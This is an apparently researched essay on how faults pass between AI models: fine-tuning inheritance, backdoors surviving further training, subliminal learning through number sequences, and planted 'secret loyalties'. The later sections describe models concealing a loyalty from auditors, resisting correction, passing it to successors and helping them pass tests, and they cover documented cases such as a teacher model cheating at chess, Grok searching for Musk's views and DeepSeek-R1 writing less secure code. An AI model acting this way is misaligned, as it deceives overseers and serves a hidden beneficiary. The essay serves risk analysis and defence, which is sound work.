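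Distillation further complicates ancestry. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of DeepSeek's own large model, R1. It made a similar model from Meta's Llama. Sorting by publisher would put both models under DeepSeek, while sorting by the origin of their weights would put one under Alibaba and the other under Meta. How much each model inherits from each developer is a separate question, but neither way of sorting shows that two developers contributed to it.

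DeepSeek included both ancestors in its model's name, but a developer who trained on a rival's outputs without permission would have good reason to hide the source. American companies treat such training as a real problem. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a statement that also carries the names of IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, concedes that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", apparently meaning unauthorised distillation. It favours targeted legal and commercial remedies over broad restrictions on useful techniques. Many of its backers make or host open models, so they have an interest in keeping those techniques legal. Their concession doesn't show how common unauthorised distillation is.

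Any hidden relation of this kind lowers the true number of origins. If the hypothetical developers with 30% and 20% of users had both built on the same base model, the effective number for closed models would be 2.4 instead of 3.3. There is less reason to count a distilled model and its original as one origin, because the distilled model may share only some of the original's faults.

### The leader keeps changing

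The best reason to doubt that a few developers have a lasting hold is that they lose their lead quickly. Mistral, a French company, had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Within a year Meta had replaced it as the leader, and Qwen has since replaced Meta. Meta's fall was even steeper on OpenRouter, from 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025 to zero by August. None of these companies could stop holders of its models from switching to better ones.

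New developers also keep arriving. Lambert and Brand list 13 Chinese organisations that publish open language models. OpenAI released its few GPT-OSS models in the second half of 2025, and by spring 2026 they had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's models combined.

But the newcomers are still far behind Qwen. Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM had about 54 million downloads between them by late March 2026, against Qwen's 942 million. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which comes from the same group as the ATOM figures, said at the start of 2026 that overtaking Qwen in overall adoption that year looked impossible. Hugging Face later counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year, even between launches, which supports that judgement.

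Origins can also stay concentrated when the leading model family changes. When most developers move from Llama to Qwen, they depend on Alibaba instead of Meta. This shift offers real protection, because an attacker who had compromised Meta would reach fewer new models. But an attacker who could wait and correctly predict the next leader would still find most new derivatives in one family.

Some people keep using older models, though. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024, was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, with 152 million total downloads, and a Mistral model of the previous generation was fifth. People who have a model that works often see no reason to replace it. As a result, several generations of models from different developers are in use at once, but a flaw in an old model can also stay in use after its developer has become less popular.

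## What is inherited when one model is built from another?

A fault in one model spreads through a large family of derivatives only if they keep it, which can happen in two ways. A derivative built from the original model's weights keeps whatever the new training doesn't change. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, can also pass on some traits even when a careful reader would find no sign of them in those outputs.

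### What fine-tuning leaves alone

In fine-tuning, a developer runs the model on examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Let $L_c$ be the error on the fine-tuning examples, and let $L_b$ be the error on some other behaviour, such as writing secure code. If one small step of size $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then

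$$L_b(\theta')\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_b(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_c(\theta),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the direction in which an error rises fastest. If the two gradients are perpendicular, their product is zero and the step leaves the other behaviour as it was. Discharge letters contain no code, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on them gives it little reason to write code differently. Small disturbances do add up over thousands of steps, and a behaviour that the examples never exercise may fade. But nothing in the process aims at removing it.

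*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a base model's knowledge and skills, so the behavior it adds is not a detachable layer. The base model was not neutral before fine-tuning either, because its training data had norms and omissions of its own. DeepSeek-R1's censorship, for example, is partly in the weights and partly in filters that run alongside the deployed service. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately avoids the filters but keeps the censorship in the weights.

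A derivative normally keeps its base model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. With the newest commercial tokenizer he tested, the Amharic version took 6.8 times as many tokens as the English one. Fine-tuning a model on Amharic text would not change that ratio, and providers usually charge by the token. Licences pass to derivatives too. For example, anyone who distributes a derivative of Llama 3.1 must begin its name with "Llama". Câmara also argues that a derivative takes most of its knowledge and opinions from its base. He founded a company that develops its own language models, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

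Independent evidence suggests that fine-tuned models inherit at least the stereotypes of their base models. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a correction to the weights that makes the base versions of Llama and Mistral less prone to stereotypes. The researchers then added the same correction to the instruction-tuned versions. It worked there too, with little loss of ability, so fine-tuning had apparently left the stereotypes roughly where they were in the weights. One correction developed for a base model may therefore work on many of its descendants.

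Other faults first appear in fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, makes a model abandon an answer it would otherwise have got right. In four of five model families, the base model did so at most 4% as often as the finished version. The largest increase, from 5.3% to 57.7%, came in the first stage of fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces cognitive biases to pretraining, though its tests of random variation covered only two base models and two sets of instructions.

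So it matters which version a holder starts from. Two firms that take the raw base model and train it to follow instructions in their own ways may end up with different weaknesses of this kind. If both start from the developer's finished assistant, they also inherit the developer's fine-tuning.

### Planted behaviours after more training

Whoever plants a backdoor in a model has no control over what later owners do to it, and fine-tuning might remove the backdoor. The best-known early evidence that backdoors can survive further training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They gave models a backdoor that made them insert vulnerabilities into code when a trigger appeared, then gave them safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The backdoor remained active. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor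 Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that one configuration inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after the safety training, possibly by chance or because the model had become more capable.

That experiment concerned a developer's safety training, but a holder who adapts somebody else's model usually trains it on ordinary tasks. More recent studies have measured how well backdoors survive this. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen coding models in which a backdoor's trigger had worked every time. Afterwards, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time, while triggers for backdoors built to last worked 21%, 74% and 37% of the time. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while its more durable kind kept over 99%.

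Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This second stage barely changed the rates that Zhan and colleagues measured. If the trigger never appears during training, the model is never penalised for responding to it.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models retain backdoors better. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors planted through poisoned data during the original training and found that, by the end of the process, they worked more often in larger models. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary backdoor survived best in the middle-sized model and worst in the largest. The two studies planted their backdoors at different stages, which may explain the disagreement. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also found that compromised models scored about the same as clean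 ones on standard benchmarks, so a holder can't tell from good performance whether a model has a backdoor.

These rates change the calculation for eleven holders who share one base model. In the experiments, fine-tuning left every model with a weakened version of the fault, whereas the simplest way to allow for fine-tuning assumes that it removes the fault completely from some holders' models and leaves it intact in others. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of carrying a backdoor, and someone triggers all eleven derivatives once, at the same moment. If each derivative responds 20% of the time, independently of the others, the overall chance that a majority respond is about 0.06%. If each responds 74% of the time, it is 4.8%, hardly below the original 5%.

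Ordinary fine-tuning therefore protects a group of holders fairly well against a careless attacker, but barely at all against one who planned for it. The lower figure also assumes a single attempt. An attacker who could try a model ten times, with a 20% chance each time, would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Owls in the numbers

A student model trained by distillation has its own weights, but it can still inherit traits from its teacher, even if the developer reads the training text and deletes anything suspicious. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, Nature, 2026) demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text whose content has nothing to do with the trait.

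Their main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers instructed one copy, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate 30,000 continuations of lists of numbers. They filtered out every continuation that broke a strict format of digits, spaces and basic punctuation, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on them. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. The model had named the owl 12% of the time before training, and did so more than 60% of the time afterwards.

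To check whether numbers from any teacher would have this effect, the researchers trained control students. Students of a teacher with no special instruction showed no comparable shift. Students whose teachers favored a different animal named the target animal no more often than before, and frequently less often. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with short computer programs in place of numbers.

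Harmful traits passed from teacher to student as well. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They had this teacher write numbers, and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to innocuous questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Some of these answers called for crime or violence. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the researchers discarded 56% of them for wrong answers or any hint of misalignment. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

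The filters probably did not miss any subtle references, since a language model that inspected the data for hidden traits did no better than chance. The researchers also put the same numbers into a model's prompt without training it on them, and its preferences did not change.

In some models, a list of numbers can carry a preference because the teacher uses certain numbers slightly more often. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. Students of Pythia-160M, a small open research model, still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect. In another model family, OLMo, students acquired only 5% to 36%. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, most of the effect disappeared. The order of the numbers seems to matter more in OLMo and GPT-4.1 nano.

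### Why imitation pulls the student along

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights $\theta^0$. Let $L_T$ be an error that is low when a model has the trait, for instance when it prefers owls. The teacher takes one small training step towards the trait:

$$\theta_T=\theta^0+\varepsilon\,\Delta\theta_T,\qquad \Delta\theta_T=-\nabla L_T(\theta^0).$$

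The student then takes one step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs whatever. Write $\Delta\theta_S$ for the direction of that step and $\theta_S$ for the student's new weights. For small enough $\varepsilon$,

$$\Delta\theta_S\cdot\Delta\theta_T\ge 0,$$

which means that the student never moves away from the teacher's trait. Unless the product is zero for every $\varepsilon$, the student also moves towards the trait: $L_T(\theta_S)<L_T(\theta^0)$ once $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

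The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that gives the change in each output, for input $x$, when each weight changes slightly. Because the two models started out identical, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta\theta_T$. The student's step towards those outputs is therefore about $2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\Delta\theta_T]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs. Multiplying by the teacher's step gives

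$$\Delta\theta_S\cdot\Delta\theta_T\approx 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(x)\,\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2,$$

and a square cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's new preference made no difference, to first order, to its outputs on those inputs. So if loving owls changes a model's number lists even slightly, a copy that learns to reproduce the lists moves a little towards loving owls. In ordinary fine-tuning the product of the two gradients can have either sign. Here it can't be negative.

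The theorem covers one tiny training step and does not predict the size of the effect. In practice, students train for many steps on a filtered sample of the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues found that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B picked up a preference for some animals from its own copies but not for most others, which suggests the effect can be too weak to notice.

The proof also fails when the teacher and student start from different weights. Most of the gap between them then has nothing to do with the trait, so the student's first training step is nearly the same as if the teacher had never acquired it. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect transfer between unrelated models, but it doesn't rule it out.

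### Unrelated models

Cloud and colleagues tested several pairs of different models and found that preferences transferred reliably only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, in both directions. An OpenAI developer has said that those two models began from the same weights.

Tang and colleagues searched much more thoroughly for weak effects. They used families of small research models whose makers had deliberately varied the initial random weights, the order of the training data, or the training text itself (the corpus). They ran thousands of distillations under different settings and counted the students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The gains below are in percentage points, and each median covers only the runs that beat every control.

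| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
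| OLMo: different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurs even without shared ancestry. The fourth row shows 19%, and chance alone would rarely produce more than about 2%. Such transfer is usually tiny in Pythia, where the median gain is about 44 times as large for the same model as for models that differ in both respects. In OLMo, the ratio is only about four, so the protection that a different ancestor gives seems to vary a lot between families.

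In the table, "initial weights" means a model's random weights before any training, whereas the theorem concerns the weights when distillation begins. Two models that start with the same random weights but are then trained on different texts no longer meet the theorem's condition, and in OLMo they hardly influence each other more than unrelated models do. Only the same-model rows describe what two models derived from the same base model have in common.

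*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, in either direction, for cats, dogs and tigers. Across the six tests, the largest change in the expected direction was 1.3 points. This only weakly contradicts Tang and colleagues' results for mixed pairs, where one run in seven showed an effect. At that rate, six runs would all miss the effect about 40% of the time.

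A different way of distilling poses a more serious challenge to the importance of ancestry. In everything above, the student is trained only on text the teacher generated. A developer who has the teacher's weights can instead train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carries far more information. When Tang and colleagues did this with Pythia and OLMo models, preferences passed between related and unrelated models alike, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. In a wider set of tests, a preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

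But some of that transfer was not well hidden. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability in many contexts, and the student can learn this from the probabilities even if the word never appears in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, the effect shrank sharply, and between two Pythia models of different sizes it almost vanished in one direction. They acknowledge that some related words may have remained in the comparison.

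All these results come from small models and simple preferences. Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed work used a model with 160 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest open models. Their strongest results between unrelated Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. But Tang and colleagues observed the effect in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

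### From owls to backdoors

A favourite animal is very different from a hidden loyalty. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) names secret loyalties among its reasons for studying subliminal learning, but it uses stand-ins because the researchers found such loyalties too hard to produce and measure reliably. For one stand-in, a harmless backdoor, they trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number sequences containing neither names nor French. A student with the same base model, trained on these sequences, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. It also did so on 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teacher had never seen in training.

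The student in that experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers also transferred the backdoor through plain text, but that setup used 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. The setups differed in other ways too, so comparing the two counts gives only a rough idea of how much harder it is to transfer the backdoor through text.

In another test, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. So both conditional behaviour and a readiness to break rules during a task can pass through innocent-looking data. In every case, the student showed the behaviour less strongly than the teacher.

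A student may also inherit a less precise version of its teacher's loyalty. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested teachers that favoured particular colours, cities and animals. In 75.3% of cases, the student's preference for some other answer, usually a closely related one, increased more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald. If loyalties become less precise in the same way, a student of a model that secretly favours one politician might favour the politician's whole party. That would be less useful to the politician, and a test for only the original loyalty could miss it. This is a guess, since Zhao and Zhong did not study secret loyalties, and their teachers and students always shared a base model.

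### Choosing a parent

A holder who fine-tunes a downloaded model should assume that it keeps most of what the developer put there, except the behaviour the new examples directly change. More fine-tuning helps a little. Zhan and colleagues found that it could further weaken a surviving backdoor, but that continuing on the same data did not eliminate it.

A holder who distils a model can take one easy precaution by starting the student from a different base model than the teacher's. On the evidence so far, this greatly weakens hidden transfer through text, though it may do little when the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities. Filtering the text is a poor substitute when the teacher and student share a base. Neither precaution stops a student from learning what the teacher's answers openly display. If a teacher praises one government in its answers, any student that imitates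 them will learn to praise it too.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Its visible habits of reasoning come largely from DeepSeek, but these results suggest that a hidden trait is more likely to come from Alibaba, because the model started from Alibaba's weights and R1 has a different ancestor. In counting who could have planted such a trait, we can therefore treat it as mainly a Qwen model, with a smaller and less certain exposure to DeepSeek.

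A developer building its own next release can less easily start from a different model. Companies routinely train new models on the outputs of earlier ones, and when both versions descend from the same base, they meet the conditions under which subliminal learning is strongest. A trait that entered one version by accident could then reach the next even if the company carefully filtered the training data. Training a new base model from scratch should interrupt this, but perhaps not completely. Cloud and colleagues found in a toy image classifier that a student with different initial weights became partly susceptible if it first learned to imitate the teacher's original state. Tang and colleagues used probabilities to pass a liking for bears between pairs of different models, including Qwen2.5 and its successor, Qwen3.

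## What is a hidden loyalty, and who could install one?

A hidden loyalty serves a particular actor, unlike a liking for owls, which benefits nobody. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by Joe Kwon and colleagues, also defines it as something that somebody caused on purpose and kept undisclosed.

The abstract of their paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, uses a looser definition that leaves out intention. This matters when judging real cases, because a model can come to favour someone by accident.

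### When the loyalty acts, and what it does

Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties along two dimensions. *Activation breadth* describes when the model acts on its loyalty. At the narrow end, it acts only on a specific trigger the attacker chose, and at the broad end, it judges for itself in every task whether this is a good moment. *Action breadth* describes what the model does, from one action the attacker specified to whatever the model thinks would help most.

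Suppose the owner of a shipping line wants secret help from the models that customs offices, brokers and ministries use. The table lists four ways to get it.

| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker fixes the trigger** | A customs model clears any cargo whose papers contain a certain reference number. | An office assistant does whatever a user wants, against its employer's rules, once that user gives a password. |
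| **The model picks the moment** | A broker's model overstates rivals' delivery times whenever it thinks the client won't check. | A ministry's model looks for openings in all its work. It might bury an inspection report, soften a safety rule, or do nothing for a year. |

The ministry's model would be the most useful to the owner because it could respond to a competitor or law the owner never foresaw. It has no reference number or password for an inspector to find, and each of its actions could pass for an honest mistake. Banerjee worries most about loyalties that are broad on at least one dimension.

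Nobody has shown how to build this kind of loyalty. The loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained are closer to the customs model. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, their three models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, encouraged users towards extreme harmful acts that favoured a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. Otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which announces a research programme on the subject, treats catastrophic loyalties as a future possibility.

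### What a hidden loyalty is not

An ordinary backdoor need not favour any particular person or group. Banerjee and Aarne describe how one outsider, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, altered a leading model, DeepSeek's R1, by putting text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. Any user who knew about the change could then get around the model's safety rules.

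The customs model has both a backdoor and a loyalty. The difference between the two grows as the model gets more freedom because, unlike someone who plants a backdoor, someone who plants a broad loyalty decides only whom the model serves, not what it will do. Banerjee and Aarne think the same tampering might produce either one, depending mainly on how capable the model is.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A broad loyalty probably takes more training, because it has to work in situations that no training example covered. But a large model has already learned who a country's president is, roughly what the president wants and how spies behave, so the training might only need to connect these facts. How much more data a broad loyalty would take is an open question.

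A model that praises one government in every relevant answer has an **open bias**, meaning one that everyone can see. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying kind of subversion, because evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects. Removing the bias is harder than finding it, partly because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

A developer can also announce a loyalty, for example by publishing rules that tell its model to protect the company's interests. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with announced loyalties. Their view may be too optimistic for armies. Forethought describes a government that buys military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots might help with a coup even though nobody hid their loyalty.

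Training can also produce goals that nobody chose. These could be almost anything, whereas a hidden loyalty has a particular beneficiary, so inspectors can test for loyalty to likely candidates. Accidental favouritism towards a developer's boss has a particular beneficiary too, but nobody chose it. It could arise because a model usually knows who made it and its training texts contain many characters who are loyal to their creators. Such favouritism is less dangerous than a planted loyalty because it isn't part of a plot, but a boss who discovered it might keep quiet. If it were common, a planted loyalty would also be easier to pass off as an accident, much as Crypto AG's owners wanted the weaknesses they planted to look like a programmer's mistakes.

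### Access and motive

Banerjee estimates that about 25 people are high-priority candidates to be the beneficiary of a hidden loyalty: senior officials in hostile states, senior officials in America and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Including all technical insiders with access to training systems raises the estimate to between 500 and 2,000.

Company leaders have the broadest access. Banerjee and Aarne point out that they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. An executive might expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities to bring enormous power, and want that power for themselves. Forethought considers these leaders the greatest risk, but in April 2025 it thought that secretly building a loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult, because it took so much technical work that somebody would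 notice. That protection weakens as AI systems take over the work, because a model trained to follow any lawful instruction might carry out a task that a human engineer might refuse or report to a journalist.

Researchers and engineers handle the data and weights every day, and attract less attention than an executive who suddenly asks for access. Their motives could include ideology, a grievance or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how much one employee can change. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok (the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation) included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added this without asking anyone for confirmation. In May, Grok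 kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification", which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). The company admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

Neither employee trained a loyalty into the model. Users could read the February instruction because xAI left its prompts open, and the company could delete it at once. Changing the weights takes more work but leaves no written instruction to read or delete.

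States can steal an employee's credentials, recruit someone inside, or use the law to compel companies within their reach. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the security company CrowdStrike, cites Chinese rules under which AI services must "adhere to core socialist values" and providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. These rules are public, so following them doesn't make a model secretly loyal. But they give the state a lawful say in how companies train models, and the state could use that power to give a secret order, though CrowdStrike doesn't report one.

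Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, whereas Forethought puts company leaders first. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Banerjee and Aarne include sabotage and simple backdoors, which a rival state has obvious reasons to want, while Forethought asks who could use AI to seize a country.

The consequences of getting caught also differ. A state can expect diplomatic trouble or retaliation. An American employee who works for a foreign government is clearly breaking the Economic Espionage Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether computer-fraud law covers someone who subverts a model using access they legitimately have through their job.

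People with no inside access can try to poison the public texts that developers train on. They cannot control which poisoned texts get through the developer's filters or what the model learns from them, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that this method is precise enough to produce a sophisticated loyalty. The examples used in later stages of training are mostly private, so an attacker who wants precision usually needs someone inside the developer.

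### Three conditions for catastrophe

Access isn't enough for a loyalty to cause a catastrophe. Banerjee argues that three conditions must hold at the same time.

The **loyalty condition** is that the attacker must be able to train the loyalty they intend. Banerjee thinks that models already understand a beneficiary's goals well enough for this, or soon will. Training could still overshoot. A model trained to nudge conversations about Korea towards North Korea's position might learn to support dictatorships in general, which would reveal the loyalty. Banerjee sees little evidence that this will stop attackers, because loyalties trained in laboratories have behaved as intended. But those loyalties were narrow, so they are much weaker evidence that anyone could train something like the ministry's model. An attacker who gets the training wrong may also end up with a powerful model that serves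 neither the attacker nor the developer.

The concealment condition requires the model to hide its loyalty from the developer and other legitimate overseers. A developer can read much of a model's written reasoning and give it no private channel, whereas a human spy can think in silence and leave notes where nobody looks. Banerjee considers this the least certain of his conditions. Lamerton and Roger's models went undetected in audits that used only the models' inputs and outputs, but they had only one narrow behavior to hide.

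**The capability-and-affordance condition.** The model must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to do serious harm. Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities would probably be enough: automating AI research, persuading overseers that no loyalty exists, or controlling robots and other physical systems. He expects automated AI research to come first and considers persuading overseers speculative. In their policy report, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might gain them in the near future.

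Banerjee considers the loyalty condition met or nearly met and expects a serious risk within a few years. Nobody has measured any of these conditions directly. They also apply only to catastrophes, so the customs model could make a smuggler rich without meeting the last condition.

### Passing a loyalty to successors

Banerjee worries about automated research because a secretly loyal model that helps train its successors could make them loyal too. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that openly obey orders, and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to the one after it, and eventually the company's models design or run military systems. Even if an army inspects those systems carefully when it buys them, the loyalty could by then be several generations old, and the company's models could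 be helping the new systems pass the tests.

Until then, the only suspicious thing the loyal model needs to do is pass on its loyalty. Succession differs from the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues studied, in which a trait passes unintentionally from one model to another and usually weakens. A capable model could check whether its successor had picked up the loyalty and try again if it hadn't. It might even tamper with a new base model trained from scratch.

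A long chain has many chances to break, however. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover works and escapes notice 90% of the time. The chance of getting through five handovers is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 70% per handover, it is about 17%. These figures assume that the handovers are independent, which probably understates the chance of getting through, because a loyal model that has survived one handover may help write the next round of tests.

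A hidden loyalty also has to survive the rest of training. If an attacker installs one in the ninth month of a year-long run, it has to last three more months. Banerjee concludes that the attacker would also need to make the model resist correction. Installing the loyalty at the end of the run would not avoid this problem, because companies keep training their models after release.

Banerjee's most practical suggestion is for companies to monitor what their staff type to AI systems. An attacker who uses AI researchers has to tell them what to do, probably in plain language, and those instructions are much easier to monitor than everything the AI systems do. This should work well against a rogue engineer, but it would do little about a chief executive who can turn the monitoring off.

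### What deployed models have done

Nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate hidden loyalty in a deployed model. Kwon and colleagues have every reason to mention one, but their abstract includes only laboratory demonstrations and a single ambiguous case from a deployed model. This is only mildly reassuring, because Crypto AG's customers went decades without confirmation that their encryption machines had been rigged.

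Grok 4 is the ambiguous case. In July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In his blog post *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the conflict, noted that his stance could provide context, and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison instead asked whom "one" should support, Grok produced a long comparison of both sides.

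Grok's system prompt did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. Four days later, xAI gave much the same explanation, called the behaviour an issue to fix, and added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Outsiders can't check how xAI trained the model, but xAI's account fits what users saw, and a model with a planted loyalty would be unlikely to run its searches where users could see them. Kwon and colleagues write that the model "systematically" consulted one person's views, but Willison's handful of examples is too small to support that claim.

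CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for certain customers, a problem that users were less likely to notice. The company gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of an irrelevant phrase describing the customer, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. It used the downloaded weights to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app. With no added phrase, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the phrase described an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

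The Tibet figure is weaker evidence on its own than it sounds. R1 wrote 250 programs for each version of the phrase, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, where the ordinary rate would give about 48. If the ordinary rate also comes from 250 programs, and all the programs are treated as independent, luck alone would produce a rise this large in one or two of the other 120 versions. A language model judged the code, and it was right about 91% of the time on a sample that a person had checked. The pattern across several sensitive subjects is harder to explain by luck. So is a follow-up test in which R1's website involving Uyghurs had severe flaws on every attempt, while its websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

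CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Party's line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that these associations affected the code it wrote, though CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to be sure. The flaws would also be a poor weapon for Beijing, since any criminal could exploit them.

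Deliberate or not, the bias spread beyond DeepSeek's own weights. CrowdStrike found largely the same pattern, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller model made by training an American base model, Meta's Llama, on R1's answers.

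## Could one actor turn many holders' systems at once?

A Llama model picked up DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write insecure code because DeepSeek trained that model on R1's answers. Models that different companies build separately have no such link, so anyone who wanted to turn all of them would apparently have to compromise every company. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that one actor is unlikely to manage this. If he is right, widely distributed control could survive a hidden loyalty in any one company's model.

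### Models that check one another

Banerjee contrasts hidden loyalties, which somebody has to install in each company's model, with bad goals that emerge by accident. Every company faces the same technical difficulties in training, so if one company's model ends up with bad goals, others' models may too.

Different companies' models are less likely to share a hidden loyalty, so a government that suspected one company could give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and have them check each other's work. If one had a hidden loyalty, the other two should flag the discrepancy. This could work even if two of the three were disloyal, because models loyal to different people have little reason to cover for each other.

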